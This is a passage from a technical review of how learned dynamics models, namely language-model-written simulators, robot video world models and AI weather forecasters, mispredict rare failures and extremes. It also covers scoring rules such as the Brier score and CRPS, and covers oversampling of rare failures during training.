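When the sample did contain a contact, the language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts on the one-dimensional cart and pendulum, for instance that a cart reaching position 8 stays there with zero speed. Two of the six incorrect programs covered only situations close to the recorded contacts, and the test rejected them. The other four included the correct pendulum stop but added a second one that doesn't exist, so they predicted too much danger. Three of these four also passed a test on fresh rollouts, which never reached the second stop.

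In two dimensions, the models recovered the rule in none of 156 attempts. These covered disc and square obstacles, and included a version with extra guidance and three times as many revisions. With discs, the most common mistake was to write a straight boundary. Lack of data does not explain these failures. When GPT-5.4 was told that the obstacle was a disc, but not its location or size, it found the disc in 0 of 20 samples, whereas a simple least-squares fit found it in 12. With contacts from a wider range of angles, the fit succeeded in all 20 samples and GPT-5.4 still succeeded in none. When it was also told the location, GPT-5.4 found the radius every time. Stronger language models released since then may do better.

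In the main two-dimensional trials, the test rejected all 76 programs whose samples contained a contact with a disc. It accepted only the four whose samples contained none, and all four led the planner into a disc. A single recorded contact can therefore be useful to a developer even if the model cannot learn from it, because the test can use it to reject a bad model.

Ordinary fitted models had a different problem, which was that they failed to learn the wall even when their training data included contacts with it. Away from the wall, a linear model trained on 3,200 transitions without contacts was accurate to about 14 decimal places, but it predicted that the cart would pass straight through the wall. When four of the 3,200 transitions were contacts, it still made that prediction, and its largest error away from the wall rose to about 0.01. A linear model cannot represent a wall, so the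 contact data only made its other predictions less accurate. A very small neural network also failed to learn the wall, but that result does not show whether a large one would.

### Robot world models that imagine success

Some tests of robot policies do use large neural networks. An action-conditioned video model generates what the robot's camera would see after each action, the policy reacts to the generated picture, and a person or a vision-language model judges whether the robot completed its task. WorldGym, WorldEval and dWorldEval estimate success rates in roughly this way. The failures are usually dropped objects or missed grasps, which are much more common and much less serious than catastrophes.

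Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, described the system later called WorldGym. They trained a video model on a large collection of robot recordings and on rollouts of the OpenVLA policy in LIBERO, a conventional simulator of household tasks. They estimated the policy's success in the video model, with GPT-4o as the judge, and compared the estimate with its success in the simulator. They added random noise to the policy's actions to create unfamiliar behaviour.

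| Policy and tasks | Success in the simulator | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

For familiar behaviour, the video model predicted too many failures. On the spatial tasks, it forecast a failure rate of 31%, but the actual rate was 9%, an occurrence ratio of about 0.3. With a little noise, it predicted too few failures, forecasting 50% when the actual rate was 91%, a ratio of 1.8. The standard errors are large, up to 22 percentage points, but the forecasts miss in the same direction in every row of each group.

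Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the video model tends to hallucinate success when actions differ from its training data. GPT-4o seldom mistook a failure for a success in recordings with known outcomes, which also suggests that the optimism comes from the video model. A general drift of the estimates towards the middle would not explain the results, because it would make high success rates look lower and low ones higher but would not turn 47% into 16%.

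Later work found the same pattern. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared world models on 240 action sequences from four policies, covering 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. For the baseline model, the best-fitting line was

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy that always failed would appear to succeed nearly 9% of the time, while one that always succeeded would get about the right score. The baseline videos often showed the robot completing the task after a failed grasp. An extra stage of training on counterfactuals cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost eliminated the overall bias. *PlayWorld* (2026) also traced large gaps between predicted and observed success rates in some world models to hallucinated success.

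Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, looked for the point at which a policy stops working. They moved, turned or resized an object slightly in the simulator RoboTwin and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran the same policies in seven world models, which understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). In RoboTwin, one policy picked up a bottle every time at an angle of −60° and never at −80°. Four world models predicted a higher success rate at −80°, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

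The 95.2% is the share of cases in which a model understated the change between the two angles, which is not the same as underpredicting failure. A model that predicts failure at both angles also understates the change. So would a model that ignored the angle, and even random predictions usually would, because the pairs were chosen for their large differences. Choosing pairs this way exaggerated the true changes very little, since repeated simulator runs reproduced them almost exactly. The figure is therefore good evidence that the models are insensitive to small changes that decide success or failure. A model that predicts the same result on both sides of such a change must be wrong on at least one side, and if it is wrong on the difficult side, it predicts success for a policy that fails there.

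### Evidence that a world model can generate useful failures

A world model that always showed success would be useless for reinforcement learning, so successful training inside one is evidence that it doesn't. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, trained robot policies inside a video model called Prophet and report success gains of 5–17% on public benchmarks and 24–30% on real robots.

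The training method makes this informative about failures. It generates a group of rollouts, has another model score each one, and calculates

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training reinforces actions from rollouts with a positive advantage and discourages actions from rollouts with a negative one. If every rollout in a group is scored as a success, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. For the real-robot tasks, a general-purpose vision-language model did the scoring because collecting labelled failures was too expensive. Its mistakes could also create differences in advantage, but random differences would not be expected to improve a real robot. Prophet therefore probably generated failures realistic enough to learn from. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show whether failures appeared at the right frequency.

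The breadth of Prophet's training is one of several differences that could explain why it was useful while other world models wrongly predicted success. Prophet started from a general video model, was trained on more than 31 million sampled robot trajectories, and was then fine-tuned on particular robots and tasks. A model trained on many examples of robots missing objects may be able to predict a miss in a new kitchen. But breadth can't be enough on its own, because Quevedo and colleagues also used a large mixture of robot data, and a newer version of the video model underlying Prophet did poorly in *WorldFailBench*.

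The training method also limited how far a policy could exploit Prophet. It penalised policies for moving away from the original one, so they stayed fairly close to familiar behaviour, where Quevedo and colleagues found pessimism rather than optimism. Aguilar Martín's planner had no such penalty and could search anywhere its model allowed. Prophet's rollouts were short too, at 30 steps on one benchmark and 100 on the real robot, so errors had less time to build up.

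The kind of failure probably matters most. Missed grasps are common and look similar across tasks, so a model can learn about them from other robots. The wall was absent from the sample, and the model could not have inferred it from the rest of the cart's motion. A rare catastrophe might resemble a missed grasp, as when a glass slips from a gripper in much the same way as many recorded slips, or it might resemble the wall, as with a fault in one particular machine that may have no precedent. Training the same world model with and without broad data, and with and without failures, would help separate these explanations.

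### What a correlation with real success rates leaves open

Developers often support a robot world model by showing that its estimated success rates correlate with the real ones across policies. This correlation helps in choosing between policies that differ a lot, but it does not show whether the estimates are too optimistic. If three policies fail 2%, 4% and 8% of the time and a model predicts 1%, 2% and 4%, the correlation is perfect even though the model misses half the failures.

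A world model can track how often policies succeed and still misjudge how they fail. In *WorldFailBench*, the world model that best tracked success rates had an average correlation across policies of 0.60 for success rate, but only 0.05 for the stage of the task at which policies failed. Repeating the runs in the original simulator gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, so chance variation between runs explains little of the gap.

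The small number of policies tested also limits these results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for a world model trained to include failures, but across only six policies, which gives a standard approximate 95% interval from 0.85 to above 0.99. *PlayWorld* used 18 policies and found a correlation of 0.88. Neither result may carry over to a different set of policies. Wu and colleagues note that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a modelling artifact. Like the car at the junction, a developer who tries many policies in a world model and keeps the one that scores best there is more likely to select such a policy than someone who tests one at random.

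For rare catastrophes, the main limit is the number of real trials. *PlayWorld* ran 20 per policy and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* ran 90. If a policy causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 trials, the chance of seeing none is 98% in 20 trials and 91% in 90, so a world model that omits the catastrophe would usually match the real results as well as one that includes it. Generating more rollouts does not make up for having so few real trials, even at the scale of *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which reports more than 324,000 evaluation rollouts across seven world models.

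## Weather forecasting models and extremes missing from their training data

Weather forecasts can be checked against far more real outcomes than the few real trials available in the robot tests. Weather centres estimate the state of the whole atmosphere several times a day, so a year of forecasts can be compared with many millions of outcomes, including thousands of extreme ones.

Recent AI weather models are learned dynamics models that take no action as input. They forecast by rolling out the state of the global atmosphere, usually in steps of 6 or 12 hours. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

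Physics-based forecasts provide a useful comparison because the equations of motion hold for record-breaking weather as well as for ordinary weather. If a physics-based model forecasts a storm well and a learned one doesn't, the storm was predictable and the error comes from the learned model. The two physics-based forecasts used most often below come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). One is HRES, a single high-resolution run, and the other is an ensemble of 50 runs.

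### Training without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed extremes from the training data of FourCastNet, a deterministic model, to test how it handles unfamiliar extremes. A gray swan here is an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything in the training data.

They measured the strength of a cyclone by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm intensifies, and made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

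| Training set | Global snapshots removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics, roughly Category 3–5 (25% of the data) |
| Random removal | A random 25%, none of them with a strong cyclone |
| No strong western Pacific cyclones | All with such a pressure in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | All with such a pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

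For each set, they trained five models from different random starting weights, for 25 in total. They tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that counted as Category 5 in ERA5, with a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each model made forecasts from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full version reached Category 5 strength, about a day late. All the forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones had the storm weakening at first, and none went below 980 hPa in five days. Over all 20 storms, that version's forecasts stopped intensifying near the 988 hPa limit of its training data. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than that limit, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation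 had become numerically unstable.

The smaller amount of data does not explain the difference between the versions, because the one with random removal did about as well as the full one. A selection effect cannot explain it either, because all versions were tested on the same 20 storms. Smoothing towards the average outcome is also ruled out, because they all used the same training method. Smoothing and selection may help explain why even the full version predicted storms that were somewhat too weak.

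Sun and colleagues also tested whether missing physics explained the poor forecasts. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference nearly balances the outward forces on the circling wind. Neither the full version nor the version trained without strong cyclones reproduced this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The full version still forecast strong storms much better, so restoring the balance might not fix the version trained without them.

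Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem, because the version trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, cyclone paths, and Category 1 and 2 storms about as accurately as the others.

The two versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did much better. They forecast that every test storm in that basin would intensify, and many of the predicted storms reached Category 5. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones performed about as well as the full version. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned in one ocean to another.

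However, only storms of the same kind helped. All the training sets included storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of Category 5 cyclones, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water, and the relation between pressure and wind also differs.

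### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

A storm over Dubai in April 2024 tested whether other models can transfer what they learn between regions. It dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The highest value for that box in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast only about 25 mm.

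The storm was unprecedented for Dubai, but the training data contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues call the use of such distant examples translocation. They distinguish it from extrapolation, in which a model uses weaker local storms to predict how a stronger one would behave.

To tell them apart, they trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped 12-hour rainfall at 30 mm in similar storms outside the Dubai area and left Dubai's data unchanged. The retrained model's rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. It still forecast the winds and pressures well, and its global accuracy over 72 other dates barely changed.

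This is strong evidence that data from other regions influence the forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. The altered data paired the conditions that produce heavy rain with a false value of 30 mm, and even a model that could extrapolate would learn this false limit. The cyclone experiment is a better test of extrapolation because it removed the strong storms instead of relabelling them.

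Models can also underpredict extremes when their training data include similar examples. Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, which had 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Some of the shortfall arises because the storms were chosen for being so wet. Smoothing also contributes. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, with the same training data. A developer therefore can't conclude that the training data lacked extremes just because a model underpredicts them.

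### Record heat, cold and wind

Studies of single events can't establish how often such errors occur, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines all the records set over land outside Antarctica in 2018 and 2020. It counts a value as a record if it is hotter, colder or windier than any value in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. This gives 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can contribute thousands.

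Averaged over all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). Those two and a third deterministic model, Pangu-Weather, also forecast wind more accurately than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every lead time.

The learned models also forecast fewer records than occurred, and their forecasts for record events were too mild whether or not they predicted a record. For heat records, the underprediction grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an implicit soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Such a cap would match what happened to FourCastNet at 988 hPa, but the same pattern can arise without one.

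### How a perfect forecast can look too mild

The selection effect described earlier creates a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only on days when something extreme happened, a forecaster can improve their reputation by exaggerating.

Suppose that, given everything a forecaster can know, tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 32, 34, 36, 38 or 40 °C, and that the record is 37 °C. The mean is 36 °C, so a model that predicts the mean perfectly always forecasts 36 °C. A second forecaster always adds three degrees to that forecast, giving 39 °C.

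| Days examined | Mean temperature | Average error of forecasting 36 °C | Average error of forecasting 39 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 36 °C | 0 | +3 |
| Days above the record | 39 °C | −3 | 0 |
| Days more than 2 °C above the record | 40 °C | −4 | −1 |

On record days the exaggerated forecast looks perfect, while the forecast of the mean looks too cool, especially when the record is broken by a large margin. Yet the forecast of the mean would be the same if no record had occurred. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove this effect is general. For fixed information, if an outcome could fall above or below a threshold, even an ideal forecast of the mean underpredicts, on average, the outcomes above it. Raising the threshold never reduces this underprediction. The growing bias that Zhang and colleagues found therefore does not by itself show that the models have a cap.

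As in the crane example, the forecast of the mean never reaches the critical level, although the temperature breaks the record on 40% of days. A single run of a perfect physics-based model would produce one of the five temperatures at random, so it would forecast a record on 40% of days. The mean forecast's shortfall in predicted records doesn't depend on selecting extreme days, because the count includes false alarms as well as hits.

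However, this doesn't explain why HRES was more accurate on records. In the example, a random run is independent of the actual temperature, given the forecaster's information. It still averages 36 °C on record days, which is 3 °C too cool, the same as the forecast of the mean. Its root mean square error is larger, at 4.2 °C compared with 3.2 °C. To do better on records, HRES must have had better information, been biased towards extremes, or been evaluated in an easier comparison.

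Zhang and colleagues took several steps to avoid the dilemma. They reported accuracy over all weather as well as on records. They also measured precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of observed records that the model forecast. They shifted each model's forecasts up or down to compare precision at the same recall, which is fairer to a model with muted forecasts. HRES still did better than GraphCast. Finally, they selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one happened, and HRES was again more accurate.

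These checks are sensible, but their results depend on which data are treated as the truth. Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so evaluators use an analysis, which is an estimate made from observations and a physics-based model. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the learned models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, from which HRES starts its forecasts. When they evaluated both HRES and learned models against the operational analysis, HRES still performed better.

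Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with records from 1979 to 2019, and used each analysis in turn as the truth for every model. For heat records two days ahead, they found the following:

| Analysis used as the truth | Precision, HRES | Precision, GraphCast | Recall, HRES | Recall, GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 35% | 74% | 25% | 34% |
| Operational analysis | 44% | 40% | 68% | 40% |

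GraphCast is better than HRES on both measures when the forecasts are compared with ERA5, but worse on both when they are compared with the operational analysis. The typical error on the heat records in ERA5 also reverses. Measured against ERA5, it was 2.3 °C for HRES and 1.4 °C for GraphCast, but against the operational analysis it was 0.9 °C for HRES and 1.4 °C for GraphCast. The reversal persisted even among cases in which both models had forecast a heat record. Each model does best against the data it starts from, so the claim that HRES is better at record heat is much less secure than it first appeared.

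For wind, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models on observed records, whichever analysis was used to pick the records and measure the errors. When cases were selected by the forecasts instead, the learned models were more accurate against ERA5, so the evidence is stronger for wind than for heat but still mixed.

The finding that deterministic models forecast too few records held up better. ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records on the coarser grid, and the models forecast these numbers:

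| Model | 2 days ahead | 5 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 5,489 | 5,219 | 4,874 |
| GraphCast | 3,888 | 2,604 | 1,966 |
| Pangu-Weather | 4,728 | 3,732 | 4,100 |
| FuXi | 4,616 | 4,143 | 1,158 |

GraphCast's occurrence ratio, observed records divided by forecast ones, is 2.0 at two days and 3.9 at ten. Smoothing would produce this increase, because the range of possible outcomes widens with time and the mean moves further from the extremes. Pangu-Weather doesn't follow the pattern at ten days, so smoothing is not the only influence. HRES also forecast fewer heat records than ERA5 contained, but at two days it forecast about a third more than the 4,102 in the operational analysis. A model biased towards heat has an advantage when evaluators look only at heat records.

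### Information hidden in a muted forecast

If a model regularly forecasts 36 °C before record heat, a forecaster who knows this can still issue a useful warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such information the deterministic forecasts contain. For each place and lead time, the method uses how past forecasts related to outcomes to turn each single-number forecast into a probability distribution. It requires only that a higher forecast never leads to lower predicted temperatures.

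After this correction, GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records for every variable, record type and lead time tested, with ERA5 as the truth. The method fits the correction to the same data it uses for scoring, so the scores measure the forecasts' potential rather than the skill a forecaster would achieve on future weather.

In a parallel test on records from 2022, which Biegert and colleagues summarise, all the models started from the same analysis and were scored against the same truth. After the correction, HRES did best at short lead times but no longer consistently beat the learned models at longer ones. The differences from the uncorrected ranking came mainly from miscalibration, and much less from an inability to tell dangerous days from safe ones. This is more hopeful for developers, because they can use past forecasts to correct a model's calibration but not to supply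 information it lacks.

### Scores that count every day

Probabilistic models avoid some of these difficulties, because they don't have to reduce the possible outcomes to one number. Judging them requires a score for probabilities. If p is the forecast probability of an event, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all cases, so lower is better. Suppose records fall unpredictably on 10 days out of 1,000. On those 10 days alone, a forecaster who always gives a probability of 1% scores 0.98, and one who always gives 50% scores 0.25. Over all 1,000 days, the first scores 0.0099 and the second still scores 0.25, so including the ordinary days removes the reward for exaggeration.

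The Brier score is much less sensitive to a forecaster who ignores the danger. A forecaster who always gives 0% scores 0.0100 in the same example, almost the same as the correct forecaster. A good average score for rare events therefore needs a calibration check alongside it.

The Brier score covers one threshold, such as the old record. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds:

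CRPS = ∫ (P(X > z) − 1{y > z})² dz

Here X is the forecast quantity, y is the outcome, and 1{y > z} is 1 if the outcome exceeds the threshold z and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives equal probability to 36 and 40 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 41 °C. For each threshold between 36 and 40 °C, the forecast probability of exceeding it is 0.5 and the temperature exceeds it, so the Brier score is 0.25. Over four degrees this adds up to 1 °C. Between 40 and 41 °C the forecast probability is 0 and the Brier score is 1, which adds another 1 °C. The CRPS is therefore 2 °C. A deterministic forecast of 38 °C would score 3 °C, which is its absolute error.

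To focus on records, evaluators can use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up the score only over thresholds above the old record. If that record is 39 °C, the probabilistic forecast scores 0.25 between 39 and 40 °C and 1 between 40 and 41 °C, for a total of 1.25 °C. If the temperature reaches only 38 °C, the forecast still scores 0.25 °C because it gave a 50% chance to a record that didn't happen. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the dilemma because it uses every day and fixes the threshold in advance.

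### Probabilistic models and record heat

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) applied these scores to two learned models from Google. WeatherNext 2 was trained to minimise the CRPS, and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast, is a diffusion model. The study compared both with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022, before and after a standard statistical correction, and used the operational analysis as the truth.

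| Forecast | Observed / forecast heat records, 3 days ahead | Observed records above every ensemble member, 12 to 120 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| Physics-based ensemble | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based ensemble, corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% |

The learned models were close to calibrated and forecast slightly too many heat records. It was the physics-based ensemble that underpredicted, forecasting only about two-thirds as many records as occurred. The statistical correction gave record heat too much probability. The learned models' Brier scores for records were 21% and 24% better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble's.

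The last column is harder to interpret because it covers only days when a record was broken. With a perfect 50-member ensemble, about 2% of all outcomes would exceed the highest member, but a larger share of record-breaking outcomes would. The figures can show that one ensemble missed more records than another, but 2% isn't the right target for them.

Wessel and colleagues suggest that HRES does well on records because it is a single physical run and does not shrink towards the mean. But a run drawn at random from a roughly symmetric ensemble would be above the ensemble mean about half the time, and HRES was above it for more than 80% of the records. Greater detail, a warm bias, or a closer match to the operational analysis would have to explain the difference.

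The results for the learned models also depend on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Google had fine-tuned both models on the operational analysis. When checked against ERA5, their forecasts were too narrow and had worse Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble for records three days ahead, although they did better at three and a half days. So the ratios close to 1 hold for the analysis on which the models were tuned and may not hold for others.

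Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provide a check less biased towards either analysis. Against these measurements, the learned ensembles again had better Brier scores for record heat than the physics-based one, by 7% to 10% at three days ahead and by 16% to 19% at three and a half. About half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the learned ensembles predicted, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. A grid-cell forecast can't capture everything that happens at one thermometer, but these ensembles still miss many records that people at a particular place would need warning of.

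Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years 1979 to 2017, but the WeatherNext 2 version behind the 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021, so some of the "records" may have been no higher than temperatures in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records from 1979 to 2021. Three of their four learned models had trained only on data up to 2018 or 2019, so for these models the records were more extreme than any training value for the same location. Measured against ERA5, all four models still had better Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold records. Their threshold-weighted CRPS was better by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold at two days ahead, and by 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold at ten days.

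For heat that broke the old record by more than two local standard deviations of the yearly highs for that month, the learned models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble at two days rose to 55–62%. This doesn't mean that they predicted such heat accurately. Two of the learned models forecast too few cases, with occurrence ratios of about 1.5, and the other two forecast more than twice as many as occurred, with ratios of 0.40 and 0.45. The physics-based ensemble was easier to beat because it forecast more than eight times as many as occurred, a ratio of 0.12. There were only 28 observed cases, each a combination of place and time, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave.

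The physics-based ensemble thus forecast too few heat records in one study and far too many extreme ones in the other. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different analyses, grids and thresholds. But they show that a single ratio is weak evidence of how a model behaves deeper in the tail.

The learned models did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of them improved on the physics-based ensemble by 16–19% at the old record, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. For winds more than two units beyond the record at ten days, WeatherNext 2 and another model, U-Cast, were also about 5% worse than the ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the ensemble at every margin and lead time tested. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini overpredicted these extreme winds, forecasting five to seven times as many as occurred.

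### Better cyclone tracks, but weak winds

The wind errors are reversed near tropical cyclones. In *Can AI forecast the extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 storms that reached hurricane strength, 53 of them in 2025. They scored track forecasts by converting the ensemble members' storm positions into a probability map and measuring how much of the probability lay around the storm's actual position. On the 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts, WeatherNext 2 scored better than the physics-based ensemble about 90% of the time, and the operational GenCast 78% of the time.

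Both learned models nevertheless underpredicted the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, compared with the operational analysis, while the average bias of the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10%. Choosing storms that went on to become hurricanes makes even an unbiased forecast look somewhat weak. This selection effect is unlikely to be the main cause, because it should be smallest at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain, and it also applies to the physics-based ensemble.

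The training data are a more likely cause. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, partly because its grid is too coarse to resolve them. Both models were first trained on ERA5, and their storms still resembled those in ERA5 after fine-tuning on the operational analysis. Chalumeau and colleagues did not run a separate experiment to isolate the cause. If they are right about the training data, the problem is different from a shortage of examples, because adding more storms with understated winds would not correct it.

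WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), was designed to overcome this limitation. It was trained on global analyses and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which includes their maximum wind speeds. The model predicts these speeds directly instead of deriving them from a coarse wind map. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its average track error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the physics-based ensemble. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and wind radius were typically as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later.

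Alet and colleagues also report that its wind-speed probabilities are the best calibrated so far. The improvement over GenCast persisted after they corrected GenCast's winds with a formula based on pressure, so the benefit goes beyond removing a constant bias. This result shows that a learned model can forecast cyclone intensity well when its training data record that intensity properly.

The model can also produce 1,000-member ensembles, which reduces sampling error. If an outcome has a 1% probability, a 50-member ensemble misses it about 61% of the time, while a 1,000-member ensemble almost never does.

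### Missing locally or missing everywhere

Differences in what was left out of the training data may explain why probabilistic models succeeded on record heat while FourCastNet failed on strong cyclones. A record temperature in London can be ordinary in Madrid, so a global model can learn about such heat from other places, as GraphCast apparently did with rain. The cyclone experiment removed strong storms from every ocean. FourCastNet partly succeeded when the training data still included strong storms from another ocean.

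The studies of local records are evidence that learned models can forecast beyond the local record, but they don't show how a probabilistic model handles an extreme that is missing from its training data at every location. Sun and colleagues expect the failure to carry over to probabilistic models because they learn in much the same way, and Zhang and colleagues expect similar difficulties because they train on the same data. Neither group tested this. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out such a limit, and recommend experiments that remove extremes from the training data and retrain the models.

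A probabilistic version of the cyclone experiment could show which of two things happens when a model is trained without strong cyclones. The model might produce no Category 5 storms in any ensemble member, just as the deterministic FourCastNet produced none outside its unstable runs. Or it might assign some probability to storms stronger than any in its training data. Checking whether that probability was close to correct would require forecasts for weaker storms as well as for those that reached Category 5, to avoid the forecaster's dilemma. The experiment would also take a lot of compute. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it needs little compute to train, and each of their 25 models still took about a week on four graphics processors.

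## Training on more failures and correcting the resulting probabilities

FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones well only when its training data contained some, so one remedy for underprediction is to train on more failures. This makes failures look more common than they are, so a developer who needs probabilities has to correct for it afterwards.

### Why ordinary training gives rare failures little weight

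A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program draws a batch of examples and computes for each one the gradient, which shows how changing the network's weights would change its error. It then adjusts the weights according to the average gradient. If a fraction r of all examples are failures, a randomly drawn batch of B examples contains none with probability

(1 − r)<sup>B</sup>

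If one example in 10,000 is a failure and each batch has 256 random examples, 97.5% of batches contain no failures. In the rest, a failure has 39 times the influence that its share of the data would give it. These two effects cancel over many batches, so random batching doesn't by itself bias the model towards predicting safety, but it does make the training signal from failures very noisy.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this problem the curse of rarity. They compare two ways of estimating the average gradient. One uses every example, and the other sets the gradients of ordinary examples to zero. If the ordinary gradients cancel out on average, both estimates are right on average. If ordinary and rare examples also have gradients of the same typical size, then

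variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the rare ones

where ρ is the share of rare examples.

Suppose each ordinary example pushes a weight up or down by 1 at random, while each failure pushes it up by 1. With one failure in 10,000 examples, the average push is 0.0001. Estimating this average with a typical error no larger than the average itself takes 100 million examples, or 10,000 if the ordinary pushes are set to zero.

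Liu and Feng write that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as a logarithm, so failures that are ten times rarer raise the ratio only tenfold. In the example, the noise from all training examples hardly changes as failures become rarer, but the average gradient shrinks until it is small compared with the noise. The assumptions fit best at the start of training, when the weights are still random. Later, a network that predicts ordinary transitions well should produce smaller gradients on them, which should ease the problem.

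Liu and Feng (2022) point out, in an earlier version of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, that a car has to learn from near misses as well as crashes. Without near misses, the training data don't show which actions help avoid a crash. Even a crash recording may begin with a long uneventful stretch that contains nothing useful about the crash.

### Oversampling, reweighting and new failures

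A developer with only a few failures can draw them more often (oversampling) or multiply their contribution to the training loss (reweighting). The two methods can produce the same average gradient, up to a constant factor, but reweighting is noisier. If 1 in 10,000 examples is a failure, oversampling can give failures and ordinary examples equal total influence by filling half of each batch with failures, or 128 of 256 examples. Reweighting would instead multiply each failure's loss by 9,999. Then 97.5% of batches would still contain no failure, and in most of the others a single failure would have 39 times the weight of the other 255 examples combined.

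Neither method adds information. If a data set of a million examples contains 100 failures, a million balanced draws, half of them failures, repeat each failure about 5,000 times. The network may memorise those 100 cases without learning what makes a situation dangerous. According to Liu and Feng, existing rebalancing methods usually handle fewer than 1,000 ordinary examples per rare one, whereas in safety-critical driving the ratio often exceeds a million.

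New examples of failures can come from more recording, from staging them in a simulator or on a test track, or from a generative model. A world model such as Prophet can easily produce varied failures, but only of kinds it has learned to produce, and the number it produces can't be used to estimate how often those failures actually happen.

### Sampling thinly covered situations more often

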